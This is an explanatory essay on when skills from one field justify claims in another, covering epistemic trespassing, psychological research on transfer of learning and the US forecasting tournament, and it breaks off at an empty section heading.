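# Which skills carry over to another field, and who can speak credibly on AI risk and AI governance

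## What it takes for a skill to justify a claim in another field

People who have done well in one field often make claims about another, as when physicists write about epidemics or statisticians write about medicine. Some of their skills, such as statistics, forecasting, mathematical modelling, security engineering and careful argument, have a reputation for working in any field. Psychologists use the word *transfer* for applying what someone learnt in one setting to another. Transfer is near when the two settings are alike and far when they are not. How well these skills transfer matters for AI risk (the harm that artificial intelligence might do, up to catastrophe) and AI governance (the laws, standards and institutions that steer its development and use), because both fields are young and many people who speak about them made their names elsewhere. In this section, a person's home field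 is the one in which she trained or has a record of success, and her target field is the other field about which she makes a claim.

The chemist Linus Pauling won two Nobel Prizes, one for chemistry and one for his campaign against atomic weapons. He later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure the common cold. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2018) reports in *Epistemic Trespassing* that medical researchers tested the treatment and concluded that it had no such effects. Pauling accused them of fraud and careless science, and makers of vitamin C tablets funded his fight.

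Suppose a statistician who has never worked in medicine reads a report on a heart drug. A table shows that 30 of the 200 patients on the drug had a second heart attack within a year, compared with 40 of the 200 on a placebo. The investigators write in the abstract that the drug halved the risk. But a fall from 20 per cent to 15 per cent is a reduction of a quarter, so the statistician writes to the journal. A cardiologist would have to accept her arithmetic, although she knows no cardiology.

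In both cases, an outsider contradicts people who work in medicine, and Pauling had much better credentials than the other outsider. The cases differ in how much support each claim needs. Ballantyne's account is a good place to start because he defines expertise in those terms.

### Evidence, skill and questions that belong to several fields

Ballantyne treats a field as a set of questions, which can be far narrower than a university department. An expert in the field has enough relevant evidence to answer its questions reliably or responsibly, and enough skill to interpret that evidence well. Expertise in this sense doesn't require a title or a post, or even being right. He counts Isaac Newton as an expert on the physics of his day, although many of Newton's views were mistaken. He calls people "epistemic trespassers" if they are competent in one field but pass judgment in another where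 they lack the evidence or the skill. He objects to people forming confident opinions on questions beyond their competence, but not to their looking into those questions.

By this definition, the statistician hardly trespasses, because whether 15 is half of 20 is a question in arithmetic, whatever the numbers count. Ballantyne similarly writes, in a footnote about Socrates, who exposed contradictions in the views of eminent Athenians, that seeing that someone holds inconsistent views may not require trespassing.

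Most questions that people argue about are "hybridized", Ballantyne's term for questions where the evidence or the skills for answering them come from two or more fields. His example is the cause of the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous, on which palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all hold part of the evidence. An expert from one field who takes on such a question may have the other field's skills without its evidence, its evidence without its skills, or neither. He argues that once she notices the gap, she has a reason to lower her confidence, because it shows that she reached her claim by an unreliable route, even though it isn't direct evidence against the claim. He leaves open how much she should lower her confidence.

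She might reply that her own field's methods are good enough. Ballantyne takes this reply seriously and compares her to a mechanic who knows two tests for an engine fault, one that takes five minutes and one that takes hours. If the quick test is fairly reliable, he can sensibly run it and skip the other. Ballantyne answers that the trespasser is in a worse position than the mechanic, because anyone who knows that a question is hybridized already has reason to doubt that one field's resources are enough to answer it. That seems right as a starting presumption. But the mechanic trusts the quick test because it has worked on other engines, and an outsider can sometimes have the same kind of reason to trust her method.

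### The defence that skills transfer

Ballantyne considers three defences a trespasser might offer. The first is that the target field has no evidence or skills that bear on the claim, which is how he justifies dismissing astrologers. The second is that evidence from the home field settles the matter conclusively, though it would then be odd that the specialists are still arguing. The third is that the skills of the home field transfer to the target field. He expects the third to be among the most common. He suspects that the biologist Richard Dawkins relies on it when he writes about arguments for God, and that the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson relies on it when he dismisses philosophy.

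Expertise requires evidence as well as skill, and a skill can transfer perfectly without supplying the new field's evidence. Even if Pauling could have reasoned about vitamin C in a patient as well as he reasoned about molecules in general, he would have had no more evidence than a novice. Finding out how many people with colds recover sooner on the vitamin than on a placebo requires giving people pills and counting the recoveries. So a person who relies on transferred skill has to show separately that she has the target field's evidence.

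Ballantyne also doubts that trespassers can usually know whether their skills have transferred. They lack a track record in the new field, and a record in their own field is weak evidence because small changes of subject or setting have been enough to prevent transfer in psychologists' experiments. He compares the trespasser to a classically trained pianist who says he can play bebop in the style of Oscar Peterson without having studied jazz. It would be sensible to hear him play before believing him. Trespassers' confidence is not good evidence either, because people who know little about a subject also tend to misjudge how little they know.

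This demand is severe because every newcomer lacks a record at first, including those who later turn out to be right. It is harder to meet in some fields than in others. A forecaster whose questions resolve within a year can build a record fairly soon, whatever she trained in, but someone who makes claims about events decades away cannot. Her specialist rivals may have no relevant record either.

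The other difficulty is a lack of background knowledge. The skills people most often call general are pieces of advice about thinking, such as to look at both sides or to think of other explanations for the evidence. Ballantyne argues that people can't follow such advice in a subject they don't know. To list the other explanations for a surprising result, they have to know what has produced false results in that field before. Ballantyne and Dunning argue more generally in *Trespassing Onto Other Experts' Turf* that transferring a skill effectively also takes familiarity with the domain where it will be used.

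He allows one exception. If experts know at the outset that the target field has the same "deep" structure as their own, that is a good sign that their skill will carry over. Someone who understands how light bends in water can expect to adjust her aim at an underwater target at any depth, but should be less sure of doing so in a different liquid. The exception matters because nearly every good case of transfer seems to fall under it, including arithmetic, which works the same way in cardiology and accounting.

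Knowing whether two fields share a structure often requires familiarity with both. An outsider can easily see her own model everywhere because it is the one she has. If she fits an epidemic curve to a stock price and the fit looks good, she has learnt that the two lines have a similar shape over that period, but not that the same process produced them.

Ballantyne suggests four remedies for trespassers. A trespasser can learn the other field, as the philosopher Alfred Mele did with the neuroscience of free will. She can narrow her question to one that her own field can answer. She can state her claim conditionally, as what follows if the other field establishes a particular point. Or she can ask a colleague from that field to test her answer and tell her where it fails, though Ballantyne admits that an outsider may not be able to tell whether the colleague represents the field well.

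### Whom to defer to, and who draws the boundary

In *Mind the guardrails* (*Social Epistemology*, 2026), Levy and Varley partly agree with the trespassers. They hold that outsiders have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised, but they deny that this is enough. A justified trespasser also needs a refined sense of how and to whom to defer. By deference they mean taking the field's opinions and the shape of its debates very seriously and being cautious in dissent, which falls short of obedience. The ability to defer well is mostly a kind of know-how that comes from long experience in a field, so outsiders almost always lack it, even when they have the relevant skills and evidence.

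*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (Levy 2024), an earlier work by one of the two, explains more clearly why it takes long experience. Scientists depend on one another's judgment all the time. A biologist probably dismisses whole lines of research as dead ends because others in her field have abandoned them, without having gone through the evidence herself. Who defers to whom, and how much, also differs between fields and even between branches of one discipline. An outsider can learn fairly easily that neuroscientists should listen to the physicists who refine brain scanners, but it is far harder to know how much weight to give those physicists on a particular finding. Someone who learns about a field through a literature search will also find papers from abandoned lines of research alongside papers from active ones, often with nothing to distinguish them.

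This is a strong point against an outsider who weighs up a whole literature, but it has little force against the statistician, whose correction would stand even if every cardiologist she might have consulted disliked it. Relying on it is also risky, because a field can defer to the wrong people for years. Levy allows for this by accepting that outsiders may do better than a domain's experts if the domain as a whole has a bad track record. Otherwise, he would side with the domain experts, the people with training and experience in the question's field.

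In *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, a 2021 post on his blog Noahpinion, the economics writer Noah Smith argues that in practice, communities of people who accept one another as experts decide who counts as one, and they refuse to let outsiders judge. This often works well, but it can also protect what he calls squatters, who hold a piece of intellectual territory without the expertise to justify it. His examples are string theorists and the "freshwater" school of macroeconomics, though both groups would no doubt dispute the label. He also asks why Dawkins, after writing about religion for a decade, is not by now a scholar of religion, and why philosophers of religion should be the ones to judge him.

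*How Did CNBSS Influence Guidelines for So Long*, a critique of Canadian guidance on breast screening, accuses the national task force that wrote the guidance of epistemic trespassing. Kidney specialists chaired the breast-screening panel in 2011 and again in 2018, and its teams included no breast surgeon, radiologist, pathologist or oncologist. The charge looks strong if the question belongs to the people who find and treat breast cancer. A defender of the panel could reply that judging whether trials support screening takes a separate skill, that of assessing trials, and that radiologists have a stake in the answer. Both sides can use Ballantyne's definition, but they would draw the boundaries of the field differently.

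Knowing someone's field doesn't help much in judging whether their skills justify a claim in another. Levy discusses William Happer, a physicist who denies that humans are causing climate change. Another philosopher had classed Happer as a trespasser, but Levy observes that climate science draws on physicists, so Happer's being a physicist doesn't settle whether he is trespassing.

Smith's objection weakens the accusation of trespassing more than the underlying idea. Ballantyne ties expertise to evidence and skill, and he would agree that a guild can lack both, but he gives outsiders no way to tell when it does. Smith comes close to offering one for chemistry, where experts, unlike cranks, can make useful things happen and tell other people how to repeat them. He finds it harder to identify an objective test in literature, religion and philosophy. His list of successful outsiders includes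 the mathematician John von Neumann in economics and the journalist Zeynep Tufekci on masks during the COVID-19 pandemic. Because he picked people who turned out to be right, the list doesn't show how often outsiders succeed. He concedes that cranks did harm in the same pandemic.

### Contributing to a field and talking with its members

An outsider rarely starts from nothing and rarely becomes a full member of the target field. *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, by the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, helps describe the levels in between. It distinguishes contributory expertise, the ability to do a field's work and add to it, from what they first called interactive and later interactional expertise. *Expertise revisited I* (2016) defines interactional expertise as the ability to talk the language of a practice. Everyone who can contribute has it. So do a few people who cannot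 contribute but have made a particular effort to learn the language, such as high-level journalists, sociologists who study a science, and sports coaches who never played.

Reading alone does not usually get a person that far. *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), a set of notes on the pair's 2007 book, lists a lower grade called primary source knowledge, which comes from the field's own literature and may miss what people in the field consider important. Moving up from there is hard because people usually learn the language by working alongside practitioners, and roles that teach it without any of the work are rare, according to a summary of Collins's work on Cardiff University's *Three Dimensions of Expertise* page. This is a sociological account of the same obstacle that Levy and Varley describe. An outsider who has spent six months reading the papers can easily overestimate her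 ability to discuss the subject with practitioners. She can check this easily by talking to people in the field and seeing whether they treat her objections as new.

The grade of expertise a person needs depends on what she wants to do. She has to be able to contribute to the field to run a trial or build a model that specialists will use. To argue that a field has misread its own evidence, she probably needs to discuss the subject fluently enough to know which results its members have quietly given up on. She doesn't need either ability to point out an arithmetic error.

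Collins and Evans also wanted to separate expertise from political rights in technical decisions. Citizens have a right to be heard on how their government regulates a technology, whether or not they understand how it works. But that right does not by itself give others a reason to believe what they say, and somebody who appeals to a skill is claiming to offer such a reason.

### Four questions to put to an outsider's claim

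The dispute so far leaves four things to ask when a person carries a skill into another field.

1. Does the target problem share the structure on which the skill depends?
2. Does the person have the local knowledge, that is, the facts, data problems and past failures that people working in the target field know?
3. Is there an outside check, a test that shows whether the claim is right without relying on the claimant's standing?
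4. How far does the claim reach beyond what the skill can show?

The question about structure comes from Ballantyne's exception. The question about local knowledge combines his demand for evidence and background with the know-how that Levy and Varley ask for. An outside check substitutes for the missing track record. It is also the best available answer to Smith, because whether a forecast comes true or a treatment fails in a trial does not depend on whose question it was.

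A check on someone's skill can test less than it seems to. In Levy's example, a mechanic replaces your brake pads. If the new pads work, that is evidence that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but poor evidence that the old ones needed replacing. A person can therefore have an excellent record on something close to a claim without having any record on the claim itself.

Ballantyne's conditional claims limit an outsider's reach, because the outsider vouches only for the step from premise to conclusion and leaves the premise to the people who can judge it. A disclaimer is weaker. *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* argues that an expert witness who wanders outside her field does not avoid trespassing merely by saying she isn't speaking as an expert. The jury has still heard the opinion from someone the court presented as an authority.

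The heart-drug report shows how quickly the answers can change while the person and the document stay the same. The statistician's original claim was that the abstract and the table disagree. It rests on division, which works in cardiology too, and she needs only a little knowledge of the field. The investigators may have left patients who stopped taking the drug out of their headline figure, or allowed for when each heart attack happened, and then the two figures would not measure the same thing. If she writes that the figures do not match and asks why, she is safe either way. Anyone can check her arithmetic, and her claim is only about what the report says.

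Suppose she goes on to write that the trial does not establish that the drug helps at all. The difference between the groups is 5 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance between trials, is √(0.15 × 0.85/200 + 0.20 × 0.80/200), or about 3.8 points. The usual 95 per cent interval therefore runs from roughly 2 points in favour of the placebo to 12 points in favour of the drug. It includes zero, so only more data can show whether the drug works. Her training covers this calculation, and another statistician can check it at once. But the formula assumes that the investigators assigned patients to the drug individually and at random. If they assigned whole hospitals instead, patients within a hospital would tend to resemble one another, and the real uncertainty would probably be larger. She has to find out how the trial was run, and a cardiologist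 or a trial manager may know details that were left out of the published report.

If she now writes that doctors should stop prescribing the drug, her skill does very little to support that claim. The interval that includes no effect also includes a large benefit. Whether to prescribe depends on earlier trials, on side effects, on what else a patient could take and on how bad a second heart attack is, and she has studied none of these. Readers who checked her calculation may well trust her advice too, even though the calculation doesn't justify it. She could instead say that the evidence for the drug is weak if this is the only trial, and leave it to cardiologists to say whether it is.

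## Training experiments: whether general reasoning carries over to unfamiliar subjects

Ballantyne's doubts about transfer rely on experiments that psychologists have run for more than a century. When these experiments began, most books on teaching described the mind as a set of general faculties, such as memory and reasoning, which any demanding subject would strengthen. Schools could therefore defend Latin and geometry as mental training for pupils who would never use either. In 1901 the American psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth reported that people who practiced judging some sizes and lengths improved much less at judging others. Thorndike concluded that practice at one task improves another only as far as the two tasks share elements. On this view, addition helps with multiplication because people add when they multiply.

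The basic design of a transfer experiment is simple. An experimenter trains one group, changes the task or the setting, and compares that group's improvement with the improvement of people who didn't have the training. The comparison matters because most people do better on a test the second time anyway. Researchers usually express the result in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people's scores spread:

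effect size = (gain of trained group − gain of comparison group) ÷ SD of scores before training

If trained children gain 6 points on an intelligence test with a standard deviation (SD) of 15 points, and the others gain 3, the effect is the 3-point difference divided by 15, or 0.2 SD.

Comparing trainees with a group that only waits is a weak test. People who have spent weeks on a new programme expect to improve, and that expectation alone may raise their scores. An active control group therefore does another activity that is engaging and mentally demanding, which rules out watching videos or filling in questionnaires.

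### Knowing a principle and thinking of it

Thorndike's opponent Charles Judd thought that a general principle could carry over where a habit could not. In an experiment he described in 1908, boys of about eleven threw darts at a target under twelve inches of water. Light bends as it leaves the water, so the target isn't where it appears to be. One of two groups had heard this explained, but at first both did about equally well. When the experimenters reduced the water to four inches, the boys who knew the theory adjusted quickly, while the others kept making large errors. Judd didn't publish scores or report how many boys took part.

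Gordon Hendrickson and William Schroeder ran a similar experiment in 1941 with an air gun. Ninety boys in three groups of thirty fired at a target under six inches of water until they made three good hits in a row, then did the same at two inches. Boys given no explanation needed an average of 9.1 shots at six inches and 6.0 at two. Boys who had read an explanation of refraction needed 8.5 and 5.4. The third group read the same explanation plus a sentence saying that deeper water displaces the image further, and they needed 7.7 and 4.6.

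Hendrickson and Schroeder's figures support a weaker claim than their conclusion that theory helps transfer. All three groups improved by about three shots between the two depths, so the theory seems to have helped the boys work out where to aim at either depth without giving them extra help with the change. The largest difference at two inches, 1.4 shots, was a little over twice its standard error, and the smaller differences could easily be due to chance. Still, the boys who did best were those whose explanation mentioned the feature that was about to change.

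All of these boys knew that the lesson was about the target in front of them. It is harder to notice for oneself that an old idea fits a new problem. Gick and Holyoak's *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980) studied this with a puzzle by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A doctor wants to destroy a stomach tumour with rays, but rays strong enough to do so will also kill the healthy tissue in their path. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Some participants had first read about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads at once.

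According to Pedone et al. (2001), about 10 per cent of participants in these experiments found the solution without a story, and about 30 per cent found it after reading about the general. When the experimenter hinted that they should use the story, roughly another 50 per cent succeeded. A textbook chapter, *10.6 Problem-Solving by Analogy*, puts the success rate with a hint at 75 to 92 per cent.

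The hint contained no information about rays or tumours. Novick and Holyoak (1991) reason that when a hint helps people, their difficulty lies partly in retrieving the earlier problem from memory. Most participants could adapt the general's plan to the patient but didn't think to try, although they had just read it. Bauernschmidt repeated the 1980 experiment in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and again found that people given the hint did significantly better.

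Gick and Holyoak (1983), in *Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer*, predicted that people would transfer a solution more easily once they had drawn a general pattern from concrete cases, and their participants did transfer it more often after two stories than after one. So a person who has met the same structure in several settings will probably find transfer easier than someone who has met it once. But a physicist who turns to epidemiology gets no hint, and has to notice for herself that a problem resembles one she has solved before.

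### What "far" means

Researchers have argued for a century about whether far transfer happens, partly because they mean different things by "far". Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci, in *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002), proposed nine dimensions on which to place a study. Three of them concern the content of what people learn and carry over, and six concern how much the context changes. The radiation experiment comes out like this:

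| Dimension | The radiation experiment |
|---|---|
| *Content:* kind of skill learnt | A principle (divide a force and let it converge), which is more general than a fixed procedure |
| *Content:* change in performance measured | Whether people find the solution, whatever their speed |
| *Content:* demands on memory | Without the hint, people must recall the story, recognise that it applies and carry the idea out; the hint removes most of the recognising |
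| *Context:* subject | Warfare to medicine: far |
| *Context:* place | The same laboratory: near |
| *Context:* time | The same session: near |
| *Context:* purpose | Both are exercises in a psychology experiment: near |
| *Context:* company | Alone both times: near |
| *Context:* medium | Reading and writing both times: near |

The experiment therefore tests transfer between very different subjects, in situations that are similar in almost every other way. A surgeon who remembered the general's story in an operating theatre ten years later would show much farther transfer, even though the difference in subject would be the same.

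Barnett and Ceci think it is a mistake to estimate a single effect size for far transfer, because the studies differ in so many ways. They see substantial evidence for transfer under some conditions, but they think nobody has tested the conditions that matter most for many of the important questions.

### Programmes that exercise the mind

Most of the negative evidence comes from programmes that try to improve general mental abilities through practice. One common kind trains working memory, the ability to hold information in mind briefly and manipulate it, in the hope of improving reasoning, school subjects and much else. Early experiments reported large benefits, but the typical one had about 20 people in each group. It would have needed about 175 per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a realistic effect of 0.3 standard deviations.

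*Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) is a second-order meta-analysis, meaning that it combines the results of other meta-analyses. It covered 332 samples and 21,968 participants in three models. Model 1 tested whether working-memory training improved performance on other memory tasks, which the paper counts as near transfer. Model 2 tested whether it improved reasoning, language, processing speed and other abilities, which count as far transfer. Model 3 added the far-transfer results for video games, music, chess and "exergames", which combine mental games with physical exercise.

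| Model | Samples | All studies (SD) | Active control groups only (SD) | Active control groups, corrected for publication bias (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Working memory, near transfer | 99 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| 2. Working memory, far transfer | 119 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 3. All programmes, far transfer | 233 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

Publication bias arises because journals publish positive results more readily than null ones. Sala and colleagues had several ways to correct for it, and they admit that their choice was partly arbitrary. When their main test found no sign of a real effect, they generally used the estimate closest to zero. This pushes the last column towards zero and probably makes the results look more consistent than they are. But excluding studies without an active control group had already reduced the far-transfer effects to 0.03 and 0.04 SD before that correction,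 and 0.04 SD is only about half a point on an intelligence test.

The result is better supported for some programmes than for others. Only three of the chess samples, for example, had an active control group. The near-transfer effect survived the corrections, but Sala and colleagues suspect that the trainees got better at a certain type of memory task without increasing their memory capacity.

Music is the most disputed case. Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, put the effect of music lessons on children at 0.25 SD when the comparison group did nothing special and at 0.03 SD when it did another activity (an active control group). Their 2020 meta-analysis of music training again had a null result in the better-designed studies. *Near and far transfer* reanalyzes the 2020 data and attributes that result partly to a flaw in how Sala and Gobet sorted the effects. They had left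 out near-transfer effects for the music groups but kept them for the active control groups. The recalculated effect was 0.234 SD and statistically significant. This criticism doesn't directly apply to the 2019 paper. If it is right, music lessons have a small general benefit, worth perhaps three or four points on an intelligence test, and the claim that far transfer never happens is too strong.

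The wider dispute is whether it makes sense to average such different programmes. A group of 48 cognitive-training researchers assumes that every intervention differs from the others and will have its own pattern of effects, which is close to Barnett and Ceci's complaint. Gobet and Sala reply in *Cognitive training* that this is a hypothesis to be tested. If some programmes worked and others didn't, their results should differ by more than sampling error, and for far transfer they don't. This seems a good reply for mental exercise, but it doesn't apply to kinds of teaching that the meta-analyses left out.

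Sala and Gobet found that chess players scored about half a standard deviation higher than non-players on tests of cognitive ability. They think the most likely explanation is that clever people are more inclined to take up chess and do well at it. Thorndike found the same pattern in the 1920s, when he compared how much thousands of American pupils gained on intelligence tests during a school year. The subjects they took made little difference. Pupils who started with the highest scores gained the most, so any subject the ablest pupils happened to study would appear to produce good thinkers.

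The same problem affects arguments that cite brilliant outsiders as proof that a skill transfers. John von Neumann's success in economics may be better evidence of his own ability than of what mathematical training does. It would have been a reason to listen to him, but it is only a weak reason to listen to other mathematicians.

### Teaching people a rule

The results are better when people learn a rule of reasoning that applies to many subjects. In *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking About Everyday Problems* (1986), Fong, Krantz and Nisbett taught people the law of large numbers, which implies that a large sample is more reliable than a small one. In their first experiment, 347 adults and high-school students either had no training, learnt the rule, studied worked examples, or did both. They then answered questions about everyday situations. People with no training used statistical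 reasoning in roughly two-fifths of their answers, and those who learnt the rule and studied examples used it in nearly two-thirds. In a second experiment, people who had seen examples from only one type of problem improved as much on the other types as on that one.

Those tests came straight after the lesson, so participants could guess what the experimenters wanted. The pair and their colleague Krantz therefore also arranged a test that didn't look like one. They telephoned nearly 200 men who were taking an introductory statistics course, some at the start of term and some at the end, and said they were conducting a survey about sport. One question was why the winner of baseball's Rookie of the Year award, given to the best newcomer, usually does less well in his second season. A statistical answer is that an exceptional season normally involves some luck, which is unlikely to recur. Of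 the students called at the start of term, 16 per cent gave an answer of this kind, compared with 37 per cent of those called at the end.

On Barnett and Ceci's dimensions, this is much farther transfer than from the fortress problem to the tumour problem, because the place, the purpose and the medium all changed. The success was modest, since most of the students still explained the second season without statistics after a whole course in the subject. The students called at the end of term may also have differed from those called at the start, because some people drop out of courses.

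The benefit partly fades. Fong and Nisbett reported in 1991 that people trained on examples from one subject initially did as well on another subject as on the one they had trained on. Two weeks later they did worse on the other subject, though still better than people with no training.

Professional education lasts longer and is closer to the training an established outsider brings to a new field. In *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett (1988) tested graduate students in psychology, medicine, law and chemistry at the start of their studies and again two years later. Students had to spot problems such as a biased sample or a missing comparison group, in questions about everyday life as well as science. Psychology students' scores for statistical and methodological reasoning rose by about 70 per cent and medical students' by about 25 per cent, while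 those of law and chemistry students hardly changed. Psychology, medical and law students also improved at conditional logic, which concerns what follows from "if" and "only if", but chemistry students did not.

These students weren't randomly assigned to their subjects, so differences among them could explain part of the difference in gains. But if any demanding subject strengthened reasoning in general, the chemists should have improved too. Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett suggest that psychologists and doctors constantly deal with uncertain causes in messy data, whereas chemists can usually control the conditions and have less need of rules for reasoning about uncertainty. If so, the kinds of inference a scientist's background made her practise matter much more than its prestige or difficulty.

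*Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) tested whether training against confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, would affect a later decision. In the study, 290 graduate business students had one session of a training game, some before working on a business case and others afterwards. They had no reason to connect the case with the game. The case was modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, and its data seemed to favour going ahead until one looked for the evidence against. Students trained before the case were 29 per cent less likely to choose the worse option than those trained afterwards.

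This result is encouraging because no one reminded the students about bias when they came to the case. But their timetables, not random assignment, determined who trained first, and they made only one decision, on a case designed to have a better answer. Follow-up evidence is limited. Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet reviewed research on such training in 2021 and found only one adequate study of transfer to different tasks and contexts. Probability training for forecasters is also meant to teach general rules of this kind, and its results are easier to score.

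### Reading Lincoln and guessing the captain's age

A person who has learnt a discipline's methods may still know almost nothing about a particular subject within it. In *Historical Problem Solving*, Sam Wineburg (1991) gave eight historians and eight able high-school students documents about the first battle of the American Revolution. Historians who specialised in other places and periods knew only about a third of the items on a test of facts about the Revolution, and several students outscored several historians. But the historians read the documents far better than the students did. They checked who had written each one and why, compared the accounts, and tried to reconstruct the circumstances. Both the Americanists and the specialists in Asian and medieval history read the documents this way.

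For *Reading Abraham Lincoln* (1998), Wineburg asked two historians, only one of whom knew the period well, to think aloud as they read documents about Lincoln's views on race. The non-specialist was confused at first and judged Lincoln partly by the standards of a later age, but then began to ask what the words would have meant at the time. By the end, this historian had reached roughly the point where the specialist had started. A sample of two can't show how often this happens, but it is a plausible example of partial transfer. The historian's method included a way to notice and fill gaps in knowledge. This was slower than already knowing the period, and it depended on having the right documents, which Wineburg had selected.

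Learning one task can also make people learn or perform worse on a later one, which the US National Academies call negative transfer. For example, in 1909 the psychologist Kline found that people who had practised crossing out the letters *e* and *t* improved less at crossing out nouns and verbs than people who hadn't practised.

A more worrying error is to apply a skill correctly to a question you can't answer with it. Around 1980, researchers in Grenoble asked 97 primary-school pupils how old a ship's captain is if the ship carries 26 sheep and 10 goats. Of these, 76 combined the numbers to produce an age. A child who answers 36 has added correctly. The pupils' approach is defensible, because school sums nearly always have an answer and the numbers on the page usually lead to it. An adult can pick up a similar habit in a field where the available data normally settle the question. If she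 takes it into a field where they don't, checking her calculations won't reveal the mistake.

### Why both sets of results can be right

The failures of mental exercise and the successes of taught rules both fit Thorndike's account quite well. He counted general principles and ideas of method among the elements that two tasks can share. Practising a memory game has little in common with solving an algebra problem beyond the need to pay attention. But the law of large numbers applies whenever someone judges a restaurant by one meal or a player by one season. Someone who has learnt it already knows part of the solution to each of those problems, even if her mind is no stronger than before.

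Sala and Gobet draw the broader lesson that schools and professional courses should concentrate on the material of each discipline rather than on general principles detached from any subject. This may well be good advice, but their evidence can't establish it for statistics or research methods, because the programmes they analysed didn't teach rules of inference. The Nisbett studies show that people apply a rule more often after learning it. But these studies mostly used problems where the experimenters knew the rule applied, so they provide much less evidence about how often people would use it where it is irrelevant.

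Neither body of research tests adults with decades of practice in one field who choose their own problems in another, the group that matters most for judging outsiders. The participants were mostly children, students or older adults, and their training lasted from half an hour to a few years. The historians Wineburg studied come closest to this group, but he chose what they read.

An experienced statistician working outside her field can choose questions that suit her methods, but she may also choose questions that only seem to suit them. Training experiments can't show which happens more often, because the experimenter chooses the questions. To find out, one would have to collect the claims that such people make outside their own fields and check how many are true.

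## The US intelligence forecasting tournament: generalists against specialists

Between 1987 and 2003, the American psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living to give probabilities for future events, some in their own area and some outside it. He then compared their forecasts with what happened. For a typical question, they gave the probabilities that something, such as economic growth, would increase, decrease or stay about the same. He published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

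Specialist knowledge helped very little. *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), a survey of this research for the American think tank IFP, reports that regional specialists were not much better than random guessing at predicting events in their own region, and no better than those Tetlock called "dilettantes". Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, reports that all the experts did worse than simple rules, such as assuming the recent trend would continue.

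Many readers of Tetlock's book concluded that well-informed amateurs can match experts. Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin, who wrote the think tank's survey, had looked into this a year earlier in a forum post, *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022; Arb is their consultancy). Leech had also remembered the book that way. When he checked, he found that the "dilettantes", a word Tetlock defines only in his last appendix, also had doctorates and were experts working outside their precise area. Undergraduates did far worse than either group.

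So the book mostly tests near transfer. A Soviet specialist forecasting events in Canada is in much the same position as the medievalists who were given documents about the American Revolution in Wineburg's study. Tetlock also had no skilled generalists to compare with the specialists, because nobody had yet selected people for their forecasting records. His result suggests that knowing a country in detail adds little to what a political scientist would forecast anyway, but it doesn't show that a good forecaster can do without political science.

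### How to score a forecast

Later studies mostly use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 0.7 scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 0.5 scores 0.25.

A forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she believes, and lower scores are better. If she believes the chance is 0.7 and says so, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she exaggerates and says 0.9, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25.

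The US tournament used Glenn Brier's original formula, which adds up the squared errors on every possible answer. On a yes-or-no question, this doubles the score you would get from the squared error on one answer alone, so 0.09 becomes 0.18. When researchers report that one group was 30 per cent better than another, they mean that its average Brier score was 30 per cent lower, not that it was right 30 per cent more often.

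### Selecting, training and teaming the volunteers

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. Five research teams and a control group gave probabilities on hundreds of questions, such as whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013. Most questions took between a month and a year to resolve, and the organisers chose questions for which a reasonable forecast would fall between 10 and 90 per cent.

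The winning team was the Good Judgment Project, run by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers. It recruited thousands of volunteers online. They were generalists in that the project didn't choose them for their knowledge of particular topics, such as the South China Sea, but they weren't a cross-section of the public. Their average age was forty, 83 per cent were men, and more than half had postgraduate training.

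The project randomly assigned some volunteers to about an hour of training. It taught them to start from a base rate (how often events of the same kind have happened before), to average several estimates, and to watch for common biases. In 2014, Mellers and colleagues reported that both training and working in teams improved accuracy over the first two years. In 2016, Chang and colleagues analysed all four years and estimated that training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11 per cent.

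This is better evidence of transfer than most of the training experiments provide. For months, the volunteers applied a few general rules to questions about unfamiliar countries, and nobody had designed the questions to suit those rules. The trained volunteers also made more forecasts per question, so part of the gain may have come from extra effort, although Kokotajlo reports that the training also had a direct effect. When volunteers labelled the principles they had used in a forecast, only comparison classes, meaning base rates, were associated with significantly better accuracy.

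Each year the project also took the most accurate 2 per cent of its forecasters, called them superforecasters, and put them in teams together the following year. About 70 per cent of them kept that status the next year. If their success had been luck, only about 2 per cent would have. But some of their continued success probably came from their teammates, who were better than other volunteers' teammates, and teams were on average 23 per cent more accurate than individuals.

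The superforecasters' advantage over other volunteers seems to have lasted. Karvetski (2021), in *Superforecasters*, compared 219 superforecasters with more than 14,000 users of an open website on 108 questions, matching forecasts made on the same day. The superforecasters' average score was 35.9 per cent better, at 0.166 on the doubled scale against 0.259. The paper did not compare them with specialists, and most of the website's users were casual, answering fewer than three of the questions. It was also published by Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions.

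### Thirty per cent better than the analysts

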